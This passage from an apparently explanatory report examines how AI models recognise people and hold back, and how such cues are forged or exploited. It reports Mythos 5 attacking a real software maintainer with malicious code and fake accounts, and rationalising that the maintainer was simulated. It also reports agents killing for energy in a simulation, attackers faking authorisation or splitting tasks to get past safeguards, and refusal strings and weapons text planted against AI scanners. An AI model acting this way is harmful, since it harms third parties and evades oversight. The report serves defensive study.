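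Even if the norm is real, allocating points is far from physical harm. An agent that gives a classmate 15 points and an outsider 9 has been unfair, but it hasn't injured or robbed anyone, and a model might refuse to do those things for reasons unrelated to how it divides points. No people took part in the experiment, so the belief the researchers planted, that no real humans were present, was true. They showed that a description can change how one small model divides points, which is a reason to test more serious decisions in the same way.

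### Language-model agents competing to survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in an artificial-life simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known example from the 1990s. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it died when its energy ran out. It could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions listed these actions but gave the agent no goal, not even survival.

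To create extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and nothing to eat. They repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often the agents attacked. The dates are those of the model versions.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 83.3% | 16.7% |
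| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview) | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview) | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

The five models that never attacked were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary instructions and in every trial when told it was a game.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but it can be calculated from the means and standard deviations. If only one trial out of *n* contains any sharing, and the agent shares *x* times in it, the mean is *x*/*n* and the standard deviation is *x*/√*n*, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is √*n*. For GPT-4.1-mini in the game version, the mean was 2.83 and the standard deviation 6.94, so √*n* is 2.45 and *n* is 6. The same calculation gives 6 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and every percentage in the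 results is a multiple of one sixth.

GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary instructions and in one of six when told it was a game. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacked 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making no attacks in six trials.

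Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a survival instinct, because it fell when the situation was only a game. Another of their experiments makes this less plausible as a general explanation. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison was lethal. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Gemini does not seem to put its own survival first, even though it killed for energy in half its trials of the scarcity test. It may be doing what each set of instructions appears to call for, since the scarcity test's instructions mentioned killing as a way to get energy.

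When the situation was called a game, the attack rate fell for two models and stayed the same for the third. If a model held back only when it thought the harm was real, the rate should have risen. With so few trials, this is only a hint that thinking the harm is unreal may not make a model more aggressive.

The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but its results don't support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All eight models are now well behind the leading ones.

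The victims in these trials were other agents, which the instructions identified by number. Unlike the tagged agents in evolutionary simulations, they had nothing marking them as protected, so the experiment shows how models behave without such a cue, but not whether the word "human" would have stopped an attack. One agent acknowledged its victim and attacked anyway, sending its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

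### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

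It is unclear whether the model knew that the maintainer was a person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model judged the code-sharing site to be genuine but seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's first technical report as saying it was uncertain how far the model had recognised its targets as real.

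In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly suggested the people were simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue from each version or asked it direct questions about the situation. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

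With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and go beyond its task. But the clarifications did not change how often it attacked when it carried on working. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section that repeated that the people were real and told the model not to attack them, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

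These figures count preparing an attack as well as attempting one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

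To see whether the problem extended beyond this incident, the researchers built 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target and an unrelated third party that the model might attack instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

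| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
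| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models' attack rates of zero may have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly described it as too difficult, so GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. An attack rate alone can't distinguish a restrained model from one that hasn't found a way to attack.

The rates for newer models are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed no human was there. The later Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains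 the improvement.

### Recognising a person without holding back

An agent can harm someone because it fails to recognise a person, or because it recognises one and goes ahead anyway. Let *r* be the probability that it recognises its target as a real person, *a* the probability that it attacks when it does, and *b* the probability that it attacks when it doesn't. Then

attack rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

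Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent attacks in 90% of cases when it fails to recognise a person as human (*b* = 0.9). If it never attacks someone it recognises (*a* = 0) but recognises people only 20% of the time (*r* = 0.2), it attacks in 72% of cases. Raising *r* to 0.9 cuts that to 9%. If *a* is also 0.9, the agent attacks in 90% of cases whatever the value of *r*.

Telling Mythos 5 who the maintainer was should have raised *r*, but its attack rate didn't change. Together with its answers to direct questions, this suggests that the model recognises a person and attacks anyway. However, the researchers asked those questions instead of letting the model work, and a model may reach a different conclusion when asked directly than it would while working on a task.

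There is some evidence that this happened. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of its attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though it had hardly any new grounds for thinking so. An AI judge reviewed what the model had observed in the 25 runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18, no evidence either way in 6, and evidence for a link in 1.

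The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. It frequently argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and hypothesise that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the details of that training.

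On that account, the wish to finish the task, or whatever plays that role in a language model, lowers *r* while the agent is still deciding what to do. Byrnes describes something similar in his account of sympathy as an innate reward, where people can avoid sympathy by deciding that a sufferer doesn't count.

Motivated reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model that hasn't considered whether anyone will get hurt has no need to convince itself that no one will. In the replays, the written reasoning raised the possibility of harming a real person in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives a model, so models may have considered harm more or less often than these figures suggest.

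Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better than giving it the facts, and stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This suggests that the model could usually follow a rule about the maintainer but did not infer that rule from knowing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Such an instruction depends on someone thinking to name the person it protects, and the maintainer was a stranger the model had found for itself.

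Other incidents look more like failures of recognition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Correct information might have prevented some of this access, but perhaps not all of it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning in these cases, too, was biased towards treating targets as simulated.

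Wang and colleagues propose defences that protect an agent's beliefs about who is human. These could help when someone has misled an agent about a person's identity, but they would have done little in the replays, because the summary Mythos 5 was working from already contained the truth about the maintainer.

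## Forged cues and what can replace them

Anyone who knows what a restraint reacts to can try to exploit it. An attacker may claim to have a trusted job to get a model's help, much as mimics in the tag models display a marker that others trust. An attacker may also plant alarming text to make a model refuse to work for someone else.

### Claiming a trusted role

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced it that the work was defensive testing. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

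A claimed role was less effective in attacks on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the security company Gambit recovered the attacker's conversations with Claude, in which the attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay to people who find flaws in their systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because honest bounty hunters need to document what they do. The attacker then stopped discussing the job and gave Claude a detailed plan, which it followed. Gambit says the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, though SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

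Claude's objection shows that a model can check whether a claimed role fits the requested conduct, but many models seem to accept such claims readily. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they had permission and the model complied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* adds that some attackers saved a general claim of authorisation in the model's memory, so it applied to every later session. The logs probably overrepresent attackers who succeeded, since those who gave up early would have left fewer logs.

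These findings seem to conflict with the study of student cyber-defenders, in which claiming authorisation made refusal more likely. Among requests containing a term such as "exploit", Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 50.0% of those with a claim of authorisation and 28.7% of those without one. Those models date from 2024, and the students' requests were single messages, whereas an attacker can keep trying. Still, the two results show that a model can turn away honest defenders if it rejects claims of authorisation and help attackers if it accepts them.

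Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, shows why a claim that anyone can make is worth so little:

odds that the user is honest, after the claim = odds before × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | attacker).

Suppose honest users outnumber attackers by nine to one, half the honest users mention their role, and every attacker claims one. Among users who claim a role, the odds that a user is honest are then 4.5 to one. An honest user who mentions their role looks slightly more suspicious as a result, because attackers are more likely to make the claim.

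### Planting a reason to refuse

In late 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever certain names came up, including "David Mayer". A report in the AI Incident Database traces this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The name Brian Hood was also blocked. TechSpot explains that Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower.

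Rewording a request didn't help. 404 Media reports that the error appeared even when users spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, as one would expect from a filter that checks the answer. Willison (2024) noted that the filter affected only the ChatGPT apps, not OpenAI's interface for developers, so the restraint lay outside the model.

The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes how the prompt engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated this by putting a blocked name in faint letters in an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who hadn't noticed the name would not have known why.

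Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used an automated search to find short strings that caused a guard model to reject harmless requests. Strings of about 30 characters, with no obviously harmful meaning, made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. The researchers also trained ChatGPT on 20 doctored examples, after which it refused 78% of requests.

Both attacks require considerable access. The first attacker needs a copy of the guard and a way to add text to the victim's requests. The second needs a way to alter the model's training data. An organisation that takes prompt templates or training data from strangers could give an attacker that access, but an ordinary visitor to a chatbot has neither kind.

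Anthropic published a string that made Claude stop answering, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who could get the string into text that Claude read could also stop it, and that Claude would keep stopping for as long as the string stayed in the saved conversation. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post in the voice of an AI agent, recounts that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. The agent's scheduled tasks then failed without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The owner of another site, aphyr, used the string to keep Claude from reading certain pages. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

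Provoking a false restraint is much more useful to someone who has written malicious software that a model is scanning. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, reports a case from June in which attackers put text about nuclear and biological weapons in a program's comment. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a language model reads them. In August, the security company ESET described a similar comment in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

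These cases show what the attackers intended, but not that the trick worked. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives some evidence on whether it does. Cisco Talos collected 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysts, and the best techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The figure covers both text meant to provoke refusals and text that forges a cue of harmlessness. One attacker added a comment telling AI readers that a malicious script only generated prime numbers, and at least four others copied it word for word.

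The effect of a planted phrase depends on what the system does after the model refuses. A scanner that passes any file the model won't examine will let the malware through, while one that treats a refusal as suspicious will draw attention to the file. ESET recommends further checks whenever a model gives no output, and advises against letting any single model declare code safe. Such checks take time, though. *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues that a refusal can delay an investigation long enough for an attacker to finish, and that security teams should therefore be able to set their own safeguards.

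### Checking who is asking

A verified identity can replace a claimed role. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how OpenAI later added tiers for people who could show that they were defenders. The checks for individuals include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

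OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers, Blue and Red. Since October 2026, individual members have also needed a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to use a member's account. Approved users get fewer refusals, but the company can still block requests that look dangerous or ambiguous. Some models require the higher tier. Blue members, for example, get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra.

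A credential helps because it is harder to fake than a claim. If half of honest users obtain one but only 1% of attackers do, holding one multiplies the odds that a user is honest by 50. In the earlier example, the odds would rise from 9:1 to 450:1. These percentages are invented, and a credential's real value depends on how many attackers obtain it, which the list of requirements does not show.

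Verification also excludes some honest people. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it rejects individual applicants whose documents show they are under 18. It removed some Blue members' access because of an error in its verification process, then told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Honest users without a credential still depend on how well the model judges their requests.

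A credential also doesn't establish what a person intends to do. Daybreak members may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, but a model usually can't check who owns a system. Biology presents the same problem. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which shares a model with Fable 5 but lacks some of its safeguards, to selected defenders, and the article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* mentions a similar route for some biology researchers. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the company disrupted several cases in which scientists were doing research that could aid weapons development, and that it could not determine whether the work was legitimate.

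### Judging the answer

Developers can instead train a model to judge the answer it is about to give. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method based on this idea, called safe-completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The older o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. GPT-5 withheld the details and offered general guidance even when the request was neutral.

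During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
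| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A model trained this way gains little by refusing everything that sounds alarming, since an unexplained refusal earns almost nothing. But one weakness of multiplying the scores is that a slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a safe one if it is helpful enough, as the last row shows. Whether this happens depends on how severely the safety grader marks minor violations.

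To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training. They collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe-completions was safer on requests that could have both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other version on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones.

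Judging the answer also makes a forged cue less valuable. Under OpenAI's policy, a model may give a general overview of how car thieves work, but it should refuse even that if the user announces an intention to do harm. An attacker who hides the intention therefore gains only the overview, which the policy lets anyone have. The attacker can still change the cue with little effort, but *g* is much smaller in the earlier condition for a worthwhile attempt, *p* × *g* > *c*.

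The method depends on its graders, which are also models and may rely on surface cues, like the guards that passed harmful answers because the answers began with a refusal. It also can't stop an attacker from combining individually acceptable answers into something dangerous.

Other researchers try to improve refusals without changing when a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. This makes a mistaken refusal less frustrating for the user but doesn't prevent it.

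### Reasoning about a written policy

Safe-completions builds on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used for o1 and o3 that teaches a model to consult a safety policy as it reasons. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, before further training with reinforcement learning.

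A written policy can describe harm in general terms, so a model that reasons well about it should need fewer examples of each kind of harm. But the model first has to recognize that the policy applies. In the fireworks example, o3 identified a weapons rule and concluded that it must refuse when the wording was more malicious, but treated the neutrally worded request as an engineering calculation. OpenAI chose this single pair of requests to illustrate the problem, but it shows that a model can depend on wording even after learning to reason about policy.

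Reasoning can also lead a model to excuse a request. In one of the Talos logs, a model judged that a bulk-mail operation resembled phishing (using deceptive messages to steal information). It reversed that judgment when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were the operator's own users. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model then invented another justification, which the names of the data files contradicted. Mythos 5 similarly concluded, for poor reasons, that a real software maintainer was simulated.

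OpenAI sets out more broadly how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should treat instructions as normally the clearest sign of what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI. Where instructions don't cover a situation, models should use judgement guided by the values. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

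Unlike a list of forbidden subjects, a principle such as harm minimisation covers cases that no one thought to list. Whether training on reasons makes a model apply the principle in those cases is an empirical question. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Kim and Kim's experiment, in which a model answered far more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones if it had learned to give reasons without a stock refusal.

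That result concerns false restraint. Teaching reasons did not reduce missed harms, and slightly increased them on one test. OpenAI's controlled experiment showed better safety on ambiguous requests, but both versions of its model could have learned reasons, and they differed in what training rewarded. The evidence that reasons generalize better than refusals is therefore fairly good for harmless requests that look harmful, but weak for new kinds of harmful request.

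### Reading the whole exchange

Some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless. In the campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the attackers' software divided the work into small technical tasks that appeared legitimate in isolation, but the sustained pattern of activity eventually triggered detection. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can use such patterns, unlike a restraint that judges each message separately.

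Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose attackers are 1.5 times as likely as honest users to request each of ten tasks. If the requests are independent, requesting all ten multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. If only one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the odds are still about 17 to 1 that this user is honest, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. Honest security testers also tend to request these tasks together, so the real evidence would be weaker.

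An attacker can avoid this by dividing the tasks between conversations. With two tasks in each of five conversations, each conversation raises the odds by a factor of only 2.25. In the Talos logs, attackers split their work this way. Infosecurity Magazine describes a toolkit that divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. To detect such an attack, a developer has to connect activity across sessions, and perhaps across accounts.

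Detection can also come late, because a pattern takes time to emerge. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign only after some intrusions had succeeded, and took ten days to map its extent and ban the accounts involved. It has since improved its cybersecurity classifiers and is developing systems for earlier detection. The campaign shows that patterns across many requests can expose an attack, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this method misses attacks or raises false alarms.

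### How far a patch reaches

Developers often repair a restraint by training it on the cases it got wrong. Suppose a model misses harmful requests written in a technical style, and its developers add examples of them. If all the technical requests in the new data are harmful, the rule "refuse if the request contains an alarming word or sounds technical" will fit that data perfectly. A model that learns this rule has only added a second cue, so it will still miss harmful requests in other styles, and it will now refuse harmless technical requests from engineers.

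Several earlier results fit this account. Karne's guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm when its training included no harmless counterparts, and training against hidden instructions led another model to treat whatever came at the end of a prompt as suspect. Current models also do much better on XSTest than on FalseReject, which may be another sign of narrow patches.

Patching an exact cue is the narrowest fix. TechSpot found that "David Mayer" no longer stopped ChatGPT, but five other names still did. Anthropic had disabled its test string by May 2026, but in June attackers were planting text about weapons, which doesn't require a special string. An automated search such as Zhang, Xiong and Mao's can look for a new string as soon as a developer blocks the old one.

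Other fixes have worked well beyond their training examples. Moving the coin in just a few CoinRun levels changed what the agent pursued in the rest. Lu and colleagues used lookalikes from XSTest, which also made Llama 3 better at handling those in OR-Bench. Like Karne's more balanced training data, these examples made the old cue a poor predictor of the right answer.

Even a good patch may not carry over to inputs unlike its training examples. Karne's balanced data made the guard worse on XSTest's harmless questions, whose alarming words had rarely appeared in harmless training examples. Xue and colleagues' safety training raised refusal of the harmless triggers by 67.8 percentage points. About 99% of that rise carried over when the same content was reworded, but only 64% when several details were missing. A patch may similarly work almost fully on paraphrases but only partly on more distant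 variants.

Testing a patch on new examples of the same failure will therefore make it look better than it is. A stricter test leaves whole kinds of variant out of the training data, as Tsatsos did with probes. It should also include harmless cases that contain the new cue, because a patch that only adds a cue will wrongly trigger restraint in them.

### The case for keeping some crude cues

Simple filters have advantages that a model's judgement lacks. They are fast, need little compute, and give the same result every time. Anyone with access to the list can see exactly what it blocks. Users worked out which names stopped ChatGPT because the filter was consistent, whereas a learned refusal can vary with the wording. The filter also kept the app from repeating the false story about Brian Hood, since the app could not write his name.

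A simple rule can also resist an attack that works on a model. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis which found that ordinary pattern-matching rules still detected malware containing planted weapons text. Such rules don't interpret the text, so it can't trigger a refusal. Fetterman notes that text meant to influence a model must be readable, so defenders can search for it to detect the attack.

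Predictability also helps attackers. Olejnik warns that a reserved string in a document could end an automated audit before its checks run. This is a good reason to let a crude cue trigger a closer look instead of ending the task.

In the invented example from the start of the report, 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, and the filter flagged 96 of those along with 495 harmless ones. If a slower, more careful classifier then read only the 591 flagged requests and judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would block about 91 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones. False restraints would fall by 95%, and the slower classifier would read less than 6% of the traffic.

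The second-stage classifier can't block requests that the filter misses. If people with harmful aims learn which words to avoid, and the cue appears in only 20 of every 100 requests they make, the classifier receives those 20 and blocks 19. The other 81 get through, and a better classifier could stop only one of them.
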